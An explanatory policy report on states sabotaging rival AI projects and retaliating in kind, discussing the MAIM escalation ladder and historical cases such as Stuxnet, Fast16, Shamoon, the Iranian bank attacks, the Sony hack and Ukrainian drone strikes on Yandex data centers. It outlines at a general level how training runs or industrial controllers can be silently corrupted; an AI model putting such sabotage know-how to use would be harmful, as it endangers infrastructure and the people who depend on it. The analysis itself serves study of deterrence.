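# Reciprocal sabotage: retaliation against an attacking state's AI data centers, laboratories and companies

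## What is reciprocal sabotage between states with AI projects?

Reciprocal sabotage is when one state damages another's artificial intelligence (AI) project and the victim retaliates against the same kind of asset in the attacking state, whether a data center, a laboratory or an AI company. Suppose state A's intelligence service hides code in a training cluster in state B, where a company is building its next model on tens of thousands of chips wired to work as one machine. The code introduces small errors into the calculations, so the model turns out worse than its designers expected. The company spends three months looking for a mistake of its own before an engineer finds the intrusion. B's government believes A is responsible. It could protest, charge the officers involved with a crime, impose sanctions, sabotage A's best cluster in the same way, shut down one of A's ports, or say nothing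 and help the company repair the damage.

In this case A committed sabotage, which means deliberately damaging or disrupting an asset so that it works badly or not at all. Espionage means secretly taking information, and it leaves the asset working. The two overlap in practice, because an intruder who can copy a file can often corrupt it as well. *Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm WilmerHale, relays warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are "pre-positioning" on critical infrastructure networks, which means gaining access now for use in a later attack. Until such an intruder acts, the victim may be unable to tell spying from preparation for sabotage.

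If B responds by corrupting a training run in A, that is retaliation in kind, which hits the same type of target as the original attack. Closing the port would be cross-domain retaliation, which hits a different type of target. Whether two targets are of the same type is partly a matter of judgment. A data center that stores bank records looks like a training cluster from the outside, and many people would call a strike on it retaliation in kind for damage to a training cluster, although the two attacks would have very different effects.

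Before B can choose any of these responses, it must establish which state is responsible for the attack, both in fact and in law. This is called attribution. The factual and legal answers can differ. B's intelligence service may be certain because of an intercepted conversation that it will never publish, while lawyers still ask whether the hackers were acting for A's government or only living in A. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organization RAND ran four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. The players stressed the need to identify the attacker quickly, because their choice of response depended on it.

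### What an AI project consists of

An AI project is made up of equipment, files and people, and these seldom have a single owner.

| Part | What it is for | Owners in the United States | Owners in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Doing the calculations that train and run models | Cloud and AI companies own the installed chips; American firms such as Nvidia design them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them | Cloud and AI companies own the installed chips; they buy from Nvidia where they can, and from Huawei, whose designs the partly state-owned SMIC manufactures |
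| Data centers | Housing, cooling and connecting the chips | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and specialist firms | Private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and the state-owned telecom operators |
| Power | Running the chips and the cooling | Mostly private utilities; some data-center owners also build their own plants | Mostly state-owned grid and generating companies |
| Model weights | The numbers that a model acquires in training; anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model | Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish many of their weights for anyone to download |
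| Staff | Designing, training and repairing the systems | Private companies employ nearly all of them | Private companies employ most of them, state laboratories and universities the rest |

An attacker can burn chips and electrical transformers, and replacements can take a long time to arrive. A model's weights are a file, so deleting one copy achieves little if the developer has another, and nothing if thousands of other people have downloaded it. Corrupting the weights during training without anyone noticing is harder than deleting them, but probably worse for the victim.

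Data centers are the easiest part of an AI project for an attacker to find. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), points out that they are large, immobile and full of interdependent systems. They have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, and the original plan for one campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles. Most are above ground and hard to hide, and they take so much money and labor to build that the owner cannot quickly replace one. WilmerHale adds reasons to target American data centers that matter more to hackers than to bombers: they hold concentrated sensitive data, house advanced, export-controlled chips, and rely on control systems that an intruder can manipulate.

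A state might attack a rival's AI projects simply to hurt its economy, but the motive particular to AI is fear of what the rival is about to build. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr considers what happens if the United States or China comes to think that the other is close to superintelligence, meaning AI that does a vast range of tasks as well as people do or far better. It may then fear economic, technological and military subjugation, and great powers with such fears have sometimes started preventive wars. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that even a few months' difference in capability could bring a massive strategic advantage, and that such a gap could itself lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure.

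### The attacker's ladder

The best-known account of how such attacks might proceed is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It argues that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them, a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It ranks the attacker's options by severity on an escalation ladder. The state first uses espionage to learn how far its rival has come. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that fails, the state can turn to overt cyberattacks, for example on a data center's cooling or power supply. The next step is kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks on data centers with missiles, drones or explosives, and the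 last is broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help as an example of the red line that would trigger such attacks.

Every step on that ladder is a choice for the state that attacks first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say much less about how the victim would respond, which is the subject of this report. Other writers have raised the question without answering it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "Threat of Sabotage" world much like MAIM and list among their open questions whether the various methods of sabotage would prompt further escalation. They rate the risk of war in that world as high, the same as in an American race for unilateral control of AI, and count slower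 AI development among its advantages. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* also leaves open how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, saying that nobody knows where states have drawn their red lines. Analysts also dispute whether MAIM would work. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* is one defense of it.

B's expected response also affects A's decision to attack. Covert sabotage appears to have little downside if A expects B to do nothing. But if A expects to lose its own best cluster, it has to decide whether delaying B by three months is worth that loss, and a state that is ahead may decide differently from one that is behind.

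### What the reply is for

B's government could retaliate to punish A, to deter another attack, to restore the balance of capability between the two projects, or to satisfy domestic demands for a response. It may well have all four aims at once, but they can require different targets, and much of the imprecise talk about "hitting back" comes from failing to distinguish them.

Punishment means harming those responsible, and the harm doesn't have to involve AI. Freezing the foreign bank accounts of the officials who ordered the operation might hurt them more than the loss of a private company's cluster, especially if they are on bad terms with the company.

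To deter a repeat, B has to change what A's leaders expect to happen next time. They have to notice the damage, know that B caused it and believe that B could do it again. An unexplained cooling failure at a laboratory in A would meet at most the first of these conditions. Once A's engineers find the flaw that let B in, they will close it, so even a very effective cyberattack may be hard to repeat. B therefore needs a target that A's leaders value and that B can reach more than once. It might do better against the intelligence unit that ran the original operation than against any AI company.

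Restoring the balance is the aim that fits reciprocal sabotage most closely, and the hardest to achieve. B's company has lost three months. If A's leading project also loses three months, both are delayed but their relative positions are the same as before the attack. To do this, B has to find the cluster where A is training its best model. A strike on A's payment systems, or on a data center that hosts online shops, would leave A's gain intact. Secrecy helps because A loses more time the longer its engineers take to find the fault. If A has no project near B's level, B can't restore the balance by attacking any AI target in A.

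B can also recover lost progress without retaliating against A, by keeping spare computing capacity and backups. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient. They expect this to help deter conflict and to limit disruption to American progress.

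Voters, legislators, allies or the damaged company may demand that the government act. To satisfy them, the government needs to respond quickly and in a way it can talk about publicly. The amount of damage matters less, so knocking a famous company's website offline for a day might be enough.

The aims conflict most clearly over secrecy. B might win back the three months by secretly corrupting A's training run, but neither A's leaders nor B's own public would know that B had retaliated. Everyone would see a drone strike on a well-known cloud company, but it might miss the laboratory that matters.

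### The nearest thing to a real case

As of early December 2026, no great power is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project, one that builds models among the most capable in the world, and been struck in return. Covert operations can stay secret for years, so this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The United States and China have quarrelled openly over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of maliciously copying American technology, according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026), and China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The American developer may lose its lead through distillation, but its own model keeps running.

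Evidence about reciprocal sabotage comes from analogous cases, including earlier attacks on an oil company, banks and a film studio, and Iranian drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf in 2026. The closest analogy is Russia's strikes on data centers during its war with Ukraine. On September 25, 2026, Russian forces damaged a Datagroup data center in a Kyiv office building, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that they hit a Cosmonova center the next day, which had to shut down, and that several television channels lost their broadcasts. Russia's Defense Ministry announced further strikes on September 27, on Omega Telecom and Kyivstar centers. According to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026),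 the ministry justified them by saying that the centers supplied the Ukrainian armed forces with high-speed internet.

By October 8, Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies. That day Ukraine retaliated with drones that set fire to a data center in the Ryazan region owned by Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine. The center shut down completely, and customers of a bank, a mobile operator and the national railway reported disruptions. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as telling journalists, "We hit back." A day later, Ukrainian drones partly disabled a second Yandex center, in the Kaluga region. By October 11 they had also halted a third, in Vladimir, and people as far away as Kazakhstan and Armenia could not order taxis or reach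 their banks, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). By October 23 the drones had also hit a center of Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cites experts who think that restoring the infrastructure could take months or years.

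This is retaliation in kind by any ordinary reading, since it answered attacks on data centers with attacks on data centers, and the president announced it as a reply. It also did some harm to AI work. Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the three Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. He still expects almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia is far behind. A university aligned with the Kremlin estimates that it trails the United States and China by three to five years.

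The case differs from that of states A and B in ways that limit how much anyone can infer from it. The two countries had been at open war for more than four and a half years, so neither had to consider whether striking a data center would start a war. Russia said it was targeting military communications, and the Ukrainian data centers it hit had no known role in a frontier AI project. Ukraine was already expanding its campaign against infrastructure deep inside Russia and might eventually have struck Yandex even if Russia had not hit Ukrainian data centers. Ukraine also knew who had attacked it, because the Russian Defense Ministry had announced the strikes.

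## What were Iran's attacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks answering?

Iran's cyberattacks of 2012 are closer to the situation of states A and B than the Ukrainian drone strikes are, because Iran was not openly at war with the United States, Israel or Saudi Arabia. Other governments had secretly sabotaged its nuclear program and, it seems, its oil industry. In August 2012 hackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi national oil company, and from September others flooded the websites of American banks with traffic almost every week. US intelligence blamed Iran for both attacks, and the usual account is that they were retaliation for the sabotage. The evidence for that motive is fairly good for the attacks on the banks and much weaker for the one on Aramco. There is little sign that either made Iran's opponents back off.

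### Sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and oil ministry

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, is malicious software that damages machinery by taking over industrial controllers made by Siemens. Its likely target was the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in thousands of centrifuges, tubes that spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the attack works, drawing on the security company Symantec's study of the code. For 15 minutes, Stuxnet speeds the centrifuges up from about 1,064 revolutions a second toward 1,410, near the limit their aluminum rotors can bear. It waits about 27 days, slows them down for 50 minutes, waits another 27 days and starts again. Meanwhile it turns off the warnings that would alert the operators. The control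 systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone must have carried the code in on a removable drive, possibly an employee who knew nothing about it.

In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could well be the reason but could not prove it. Up to ten percent of centrifuges of this model can break in a year anyway, and nobody outside Iran could confirm that the plant used the electrical equipment that Stuxnet targets. Production of enriched uranium even rose over the same months, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed for. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) summarizes a follow-up study in which the same three analysts concluded that the attack had slowed the program but had not stopped Iran from stockpiling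 enriched uranium.

The case for American and Israeli responsibility rests mainly on journalism. In June 2012 the New York Times, citing participants in the program, reported that President Obama had secretly ordered attacks on Iran's enrichment computers and that the United States and Israel had released Stuxnet together, as The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) recounts. Anderson and Sadjadpour's Carnegie Endowment report dates the start of the operation, code-named Olympic Games, to 2007. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy agency, had already said in November 2010 that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted the same month that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

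An older program, Fast16, may be a better model for the sabotage of an AI training run. It spreads through a network and quietly changes the results of high-precision calculations. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges that it was probably American and that it was deployed against Iran years before Stuxnet. Researchers at Symantec and Carbon Black found that it interferes with simulations of high explosives only once the simulated material passes a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter. According to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026), uranium reaches that density only under the shock compression of an imploding bomb. This analysis appeared in May 2026, long after the program was deployed. If Iranian engineers took the wrong results for their own mistakes, their government would not have known there was an attack to retaliate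 for.

The attack on the oil industry was cruder and easy to notice. In late April 2012 a wiper, malicious software that destroys data, struck computers in Iran's oil sector, and the websites of the oil ministry and the national oil company went down. An Iranian official first played down the loss and then conceded that some users' data was gone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Latest cyberattack on Iran targets oil export facilities*, while the authorities said that oil exports continued. The Russian security company Kaspersky later examined images of the damaged hard drives and announced that about three in four of the targeted machines had lost all their data and that similar incidents went back to December 2011 (Kaspersky, 2012).

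Kaspersky never found a copy of the wiper, because the program had erased itself. Some leftover file names resembled those of Stuxnet and a related spying program, Duqu, but Kaspersky's *What was that Wiper thing?* does not conclude that the same people made them. The only direct attribution comes from unnamed US and other Western officials, who told the Washington Post in June 2012, in a report relayed by RFE/RL, that Israel had run the operation alone and had caught the Americans off guard. There is much less evidence about who made the wiper than about who made Stuxnet. Iran's leaders may have known more, or may have assumed that the same two countries were behind both.

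### Shamoon

On August 15, 2012, more than 55,000 Saudi Aramco employees stayed home to prepare for one of the holiest nights of the Muslim year. At 11:08 that morning, someone with privileged access to the company's network launched a destructive program, according to Perlroth's *Details of cyber attack against Saudi energy giant* (2012) in the New York Times. The program, which researchers named Shamoon after a word in its code, overwrote files and left behind an image of a burning American flag. Most accounts say it wiped about 30,000 computers, three-quarters of the company's office machines, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* gives a figure of about 35,000. Former CIA officials told Global Issues' *Saudi Insider Likely Key to Aramco Cyber-Attack* (2012) that the attackers had people inside the company, which would explain how they reached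 workstations with no internet connection.

Oil kept flowing after the attack, and Aramco's chief executive, Khalid al-Falih, said in a statement quoted by Datamation that exploration, production and distribution were unaffected. About two weeks after the attack, the company announced that it had restored its main internal network, according to SecurityWeek. Shortly before that, on August 27, one of its websites was still down and emails to its headquarters bounced, The Washington Times (2012) found. Accounts differ on what happened to the machines. US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that all 30,000 had become useless and that the company had to replace them, in an October speech reproduced in Lawfare's *SecDef Panetta Speech on Cybersecurity*. A Brookings article responding to the speech says the company disinfected them instead. Neither Aramco nor Panetta was a neutral source, since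 Aramco had customers to reassure and Panetta wanted Congress to pass a cybersecurity law.

Wiping the laptops of an AI company's staff would cause weeks of disorder, but a training cluster on a separate network might keep running, much as Aramco's oil wells did when its office computers were wiped. The engineers who monitor the cluster would still need working computers, though, so the loss would probably affect the cluster sooner than it would a well.

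Less than two weeks later hackers also knocked RasGas, a large gas producer in Qatar, offline. Panetta described that attack as similar to Shamoon.

A previously unknown group, the Cutting Sword of Justice, claimed the Aramco attack as a protest against the Saudi royal family's support for "oppressive measures" in countries such as Syria, Bahrain and Yemen. The Saudi interior ministry blamed organized hackers from several foreign countries, and the head of Aramco's inquiry said they had targeted the kingdom's whole economy, according to Al Arabiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012). American officials suspected Iran from early on, and Shanker and Sanger's *U.S. suspects Iran behind wave of cyberattacks* (2012) reported that US intelligence was increasingly convinced of it. The article, which also ran as *Iran’s Hand Is Suspected in Computer Attacks* (2012), cautioned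 that there was no hard evidence of the Iranian government's approval. CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, a case record for lawyers, also notes that the Americans offered no specific evidence in public.

The Saudi state owned all of Aramco when Shamoon struck, and first sold shares to the public in 2019. Panetta nonetheless called Shamoon "probably the most destructive attack that the private sector has seen to date." Press reports blamed Stuxnet on the United States and Israel, and the April wiper on Israel alone, so Saudi Arabia was not the presumed saboteur. Shamoon therefore does not fit the common description of it as an attack on a private company by a state that was hitting back at its saboteur.

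If Iran blamed the United States, the attack on Saudi Aramco is hard to explain as retaliation. Carr (2012), in *Ridiculous Administration Premise on U.S., Iran, and Saudi Aramco*, asks why Iran would take revenge on somebody else, and thinks it was telling the Saudis not to pump more oil while sanctions kept Iranian oil off the market. His view has some support in press reports from the time, quoted by emptywheel (2012), that Aramco was increasing supplies to customers who could no longer buy from Iran. An analysis from Brookings also interprets the attack as a message to Iran's neighbors, warning the Saudi and Qatari governments that Iran could attack their economies.

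Carr is too quick to rule out a state answering one country by striking another. A weaker state may well attack its enemy's friend if the enemy is out of reach, and the burning flag suggests that the attackers had America in mind. The motive Carr proposes is still at least as plausible as revenge. Iran may also have had both motives, and copied the method of the April attack to settle a quarrel with Riyadh over oil.

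### Operation Ababil

The attacks on American banks did far less damage but went on much longer. On September 18, 2012, a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters announced that it would attack two US financial institutions over an anti-Islamic video, in a campaign it called Operation Ababil. Tom's Guide identifies the video as "Innocence of Muslims" and lists Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and the New York Stock Exchange among the targets. These were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that customers cannot reach it. According to EBSCO, the second phase began on December 10, and the group declared the operation over on January 29, 2013, after the video disappeared from YouTube. It then announced a third phase on March 5 because the video was still online.

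Most of the detail about the bank attacks comes from the 2016 indictment of seven Iranians, so these are prosecutors' allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, the men worked for two Iranian computer companies sponsored by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. One of them received credit toward his compulsory military service for his part in the attacks. The men infected thousands of computers around the world and used them to flood 46 companies, most of them in finance, with traffic on more than 176 days. From September 2012 until about May 2013, they attacked nearly every week, between Tuesday and Thursday, during American business hours.

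At the peak, 140 gigabits of data a second hit the victims' servers, which for some was three times what their equipment could handle, according to the indictment, as quoted by Motherboard. Hundreds of thousands of customers could not get into their accounts online, but the attackers stole no customer data. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars dealing with the attacks, or at most about two million each if they split the cost evenly. Panetta called the scale and speed of the attacks unprecedented, but the Brookings article cites an executive at Prolexic, a company that defends websites against such floods of data, who said he had seen attacks as big before.

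The film is a poor explanation for the whole campaign. Prosecutors date the first attacks to about December 2011, nine months before the group mentioned the video. That also puts them before the April 2012 wiper, so the damage to the oil ministry cannot have started the campaign either, though it might have contributed to the surge in September. The group did act as though it cared about the film, since it stopped when the video came down from YouTube and gave the video's continued presence online as its reason for starting again, but people who wanted a convincing cover story would have done the same.

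Outside observers tended to see the attacks as a response to US sanctions, to the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, or to both. If Iran was responding only to sanctions, which are not sabotage, the attacks are little evidence of how a state responds when its equipment is sabotaged. Western sanctions had also fallen heavily on Iran's own banks, so American banks were the same type of target if Iran was answering sanctions, but a very different one if it was answering Stuxnet.

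### The leaked briefing

The best evidence of Iran's motive is a two-page briefing from April 2013 by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA wrote it to prepare its director for a meeting with GCHQ, its British counterpart. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the briefing to The Intercept, which published it in February 2015.

The NSA's *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ* says that, according to intercepted communications, the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector." It adds that senior Iranian officials knew of the attacks, and that Iran considered them a success and would probably continue them. This deserves more weight than Panetta's speech, because NSA analysts wrote it in secret for their director and had no evident reason to say that Western operations had prompted the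 attacks unless they believed it.

It does not mention Stuxnet, and "Western activities" could mean Stuxnet, later sabotage, sanctions on the nuclear program or all of them. Someone can also be aware of an attack without having ordered it. The intercepts remain secret, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check how the analysts read them.

Readers have drawn much more from the briefing about Aramco than it supports. The analysts called Shamoon the first destructive attack they had seen from Iran, with none of the doubt that officials had expressed in 2012. They wrote that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry that April and had "demonstrated a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others." But they did not call Shamoon retaliation or name the April attacker.

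TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) nevertheless says the briefing suggests that Shamoon was a response to the April attack and acknowledges that American attacks on the nuclear program had started the cycle of retaliation. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations also says the NSA describes both the bank and Aramco attacks as retaliation. This is an inference, though a reasonable one, because someone from Iran apparently wiped Saudi Aramco's computers four months after an oil company in Iran had its own computers wiped.

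Independent evidence supports the claim about learning. Kaspersky considered Shamoon a possible copycat of the April wiper, and eWeek reports that Shamoon looked similarly destructive but contained various coding errors. The April wiper had erased itself so thoroughly that Iran's programmers probably copied the idea and not the code. Sabotage therefore has a separate disadvantage for state A, even if B never retaliates. It shows B, and anyone else who studies the incident, what is possible, and A may have more AI clusters to lose than B.

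### What Iran chose to hit

Shamoon resembles retaliation in kind, because it wiped an oil company's computers after a wiper had hit an Iranian oil company. It was not reciprocal sabotage, because nobody had accused Saudi Arabia of the original attack. In attacking the banks, Iran did strike the country it held responsible. But if the grievance was Stuxnet, the retaliation was cross-domain and much milder, since Stuxnet destroyed machinery and the attacks on the banks made websites slow or unreachable.

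Limited capability probably explains part of Iran's choice of targets. American officials considered Iran's cyber forces much weaker than China's or Russia's, and Iran's military had only set up its cyber corps in 2011, partly in response to the attacks on Natanz. Anyone with enough infected computers can attack a bank's public website, whereas wrecking an American enrichment plant would have taken years of preparation and intelligence that Iran may not have had. If so, state B's reply will depend heavily on what its hackers can already reach, which may not include a frontier AI cluster.

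### Las Vegas Sands

In April 2013 NSA analysts had seen no sign that Iran was planning a destructive attack on an American target, though they could not rule one out. Ten months later hackers wiped hard drives at the Las Vegas Sands Corporation, one of the world's largest casino companies. The attack took down servers and office computers, including systems that monitor payouts at slot machines and gambling tables, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran Blamed for Destructive Cyber Blitz on Sands Casino*. Engineers ran across the casino floor pulling network cables to stop the attack from spreading.

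This time, no sabotage involving the company had come first. Its head and owner, Sheldon Adelson, had said that Iran should be bombed if nothing else would keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. The Jewish Press (2014), summarizing a Businessweek investigation, describes the attack as punishment for that remark. Iran was therefore retaliating against a private company for its owner's opinions, and the retaliation was not in kind. The heads of AI companies also make public statements about rival governments, and an offended government could target their companies even if its own AI projects had not been attacked.

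Attribution of the attack was slow, but firmer than it had been for Shamoon in 2012. In February 2015 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that Iran was responsible. The Register's *Iran hacks America where it hurts* (2015) quotes him calling Iran and North Korea "motivated and unpredictable cyber-actors" despite their lesser technical abilities. A senior US Justice Department official later described the attack as the first major destructive one by a state on American soil.

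In February 2014 Sands said only that hackers had broken in and stolen customer data such as credit card numbers, according to the Hartford Business Journal. The Businessweek investigation revealed the destruction ten months later. The Hill's *Iranian hackers downed Adelson's casino empire* raised the question of whether other companies had concealed similar attacks. If they had, the few known cases understate how often states do this. Secrecy also limits what an attacker can achieve, because for most of that year Adelson understood the message but other executives had no way of knowing that the attackers had sent one.

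### The effect on Iran's opponents

There is little sign that any of these attacks made an opponent back down. Aramco kept producing oil, so if Iran wanted to limit Saudi output, the attack did not directly achieve that. YouTube's removal of the video in January 2013 is the closest thing to a concession, but it is unclear whether the bank attacks contributed to it. The United States kept its main sanctions until it negotiated over them. The first significant relief came with the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013, in exchange for limits on enrichment, about six months after the bank attacks ended.

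Covert activity also continued. According to the NSA's briefing, Iran found spying tools on its networks in both 2012 and 2013, and the NSA had updated its plans for a crisis with Iran. Panetta used Shamoon and the bank attacks to argue for stronger cyber defenses, and announced that the Pentagon was finalizing rules that would let the military confront major cyber threats more quickly. This was the opposite of what Iran wanted if it hoped to make Washington more cautious.

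Iran may still have been satisfied. The NSA thought Iran saw the bank attacks as successful, and they would have been if the aim was to punish the United States or show that Iran could respond. Such attacks also cost each side little, so neither had much reason to stop. TimesLIVE quotes David Rothkopf, who has written a study of American national security decisions, as arguing that nuclear weapons were too costly for anyone to use, while the cost of cyberweapons seems so low that "we seem to feel we can't afford not to use them." The Council on Foreign Relations analyst thought Iranian officials had come to the same conclusion.

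## What does the 2014 Sony Pictures hack show about attacks on a private company?

Nine months after the attack on Las Vegas Sands, hackers wiped about half the computers at Sony Pictures Entertainment, a Hollywood studio that was about to release a comedy about North Korea. Like Sands, Sony had offended a foreign government without sabotaging anything. Sands kept the destruction of its computers quiet for most of a year, but the attack on Sony was public. The hackers published what they had stolen and threatened cinemas, the studio canceled the film's release, and the US president blamed North Korea and promised a response.

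### The film and the break-in

In *The Interview*, the CIA recruits a talk-show host and his producer to assassinate Kim Jong-un, North Korea's leader. Sony posted the first trailer on June 11, 2014. About two weeks later, North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations complained to the secretary-general that distributing such a film was "the most undisguised terrorism and an act of war." *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas* (DeSimone and Horton, 2017), a case study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, finds this claim less absurd than it sounds to Americans. North Korea's constitution enshrines the authority of the Kim family, so its officials may really see ridicule of Kim as an attack on the state.

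Kazuo Hirai, the head of the studio's Japanese parent company, was also uneasy and asked for changes, including a milder version of Kim's death. The edits pushed the release from October to Christmas Day. In October North Korea wrote to the US National Security Council threatening the people behind the film with "due retaliation."

By then the hackers were already inside Sony's network. They had broken in that September with phishing emails, which trick employees into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent's sworn statement (Shields, 2018), describes other attempts, in which someone posted links on the Facebook pages of two of the film's actors. The links promised nude photos of celebrities, but anyone who opened the file also installed malicious software. Once inside, the hackers studied the network for weeks. The wiper they later used contained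 the names of about 10,000 Sony computers.

### From the wiping to the cinemas

On Friday, November 21, Sony executives received an email that demanded "monetary compensation" and did not mention the film. The wiper ran the following Monday, at about 7 a.m. in Los Angeles. Within an hour it had erased 3,262 of 6,797 personal computers and 837 of 1,555 servers, according to *Sony Pictures*, Elkind's (2015) investigation for Fortune magazine. It overwrote the data seven ways so that nobody could recover it. Shields writes that Sony disconnected between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations to stop the spread. That exceeds Elkind's total for personal computers, presumably because the two counted machines differently. The studio went back to fax machines and paid its 7,000 employees with paper checks.

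Over the next three weeks the hackers, who called themselves the Guardians of Peace, published nine batches of confidential files. These included more than 47,000 Social Security numbers, employees' medical records and embarrassing emails between executives. The hackers also leaked five films, four of them unreleased. They claimed to have taken 100 terabytes of data but released only about 200 gigabytes, or 0.2% of that. On December 5 they wrote to employees, warning that their families would be in danger unless they signed a denunciation of the company.

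For two weeks the hackers' aim was unclear. On December 8 they publicly demanded for the first time that Sony stop showing "the movie of terrorism." On December 16 they warned people to keep away from cinemas showing *The Interview* and to "remember the 11th of September 2001." The Department of Homeland Security quickly said it knew of no active plot, but the five largest cinema chains in North America dropped the film within a day, and on December 17 Sony canceled the Christmas release.

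President Obama said two days later that this was a mistake. Michael Lynton, the studio's chief executive, replied that the cinemas had made the decision and that Sony still wanted people to see the film. Many cable, satellite and online companies refused to carry it because they feared becoming targets. Google and Microsoft agreed to carry it, and it went online on December 24. About 300 independent cinemas showed it from Christmas Day, and nobody attacked them.

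### What it cost Sony

In February 2015 Sony estimated that the attack would cost about $15 million and expected insurance to cover much of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony trims full-year loss forecast to $1.4 billion* (2015). By the end of April the figure had risen to about $41 million, mainly for investigation and repairs, according to Sony's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2015* (2015). The film and television business made an operating profit of $488 million that fiscal year.

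That figure is incomplete. *The Interview* had taken in about $46 million by January 20 and had reportedly cost $44 million to make, but Sony probably lost money on it because cinemas and online services keep part of the receipts and the production cost excludes marketing. Sony also agreed to pay up to $8 million to settle a lawsuit by employees whose data the hackers had stolen. Sharp (2017), in *On Cyber Coercion*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, puts the total damage at $80 million, which is still only about one percent of the division's annual sales. Amy Pascal, one of the studio's top two executives, lost her job after the hackers published her emails.

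### How the FBI identified North Korea

The FBI blamed the North Korean government for the attack on December 19, 25 days after the wiper ran. Its statement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, gives three reasons. The wiper shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and data deletion methods with malware that North Koreans had written before. It also contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure. The hackers' tools also resembled those used in March 2013 to wipe computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI said it had more evidence but could not publish it without exposing its sources.

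Some security researchers doubted the FBI's finding that North Korea was responsible. Anyone can copy code or route an attack through another country's computers, and the case against North Korea for the 2013 attack was also partly inferred from code. Jaime Blasco, of the security company AlienVault, said that people could fake everything online. Bruce Schneier found the idea of North Korea retaliating for a movie "just weird," and three days after the FBI's announcement he wrote that he was deeply skeptical. The early demand for money suggested that the hackers were criminals, and some commentators remembered the government's false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Kevin Mandia, whose company investigated the attack for Sony, said that once Obama had endorsed the finding, the public was deciding whether to believe the president.

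Disclosures about the NSA's role persuaded some of these skeptics. In January 2015 the agency's director, Michael Rogers, confirmed that it had helped the FBI, and the New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks before the attack. In September Schneier said he now believed North Korea was responsible.

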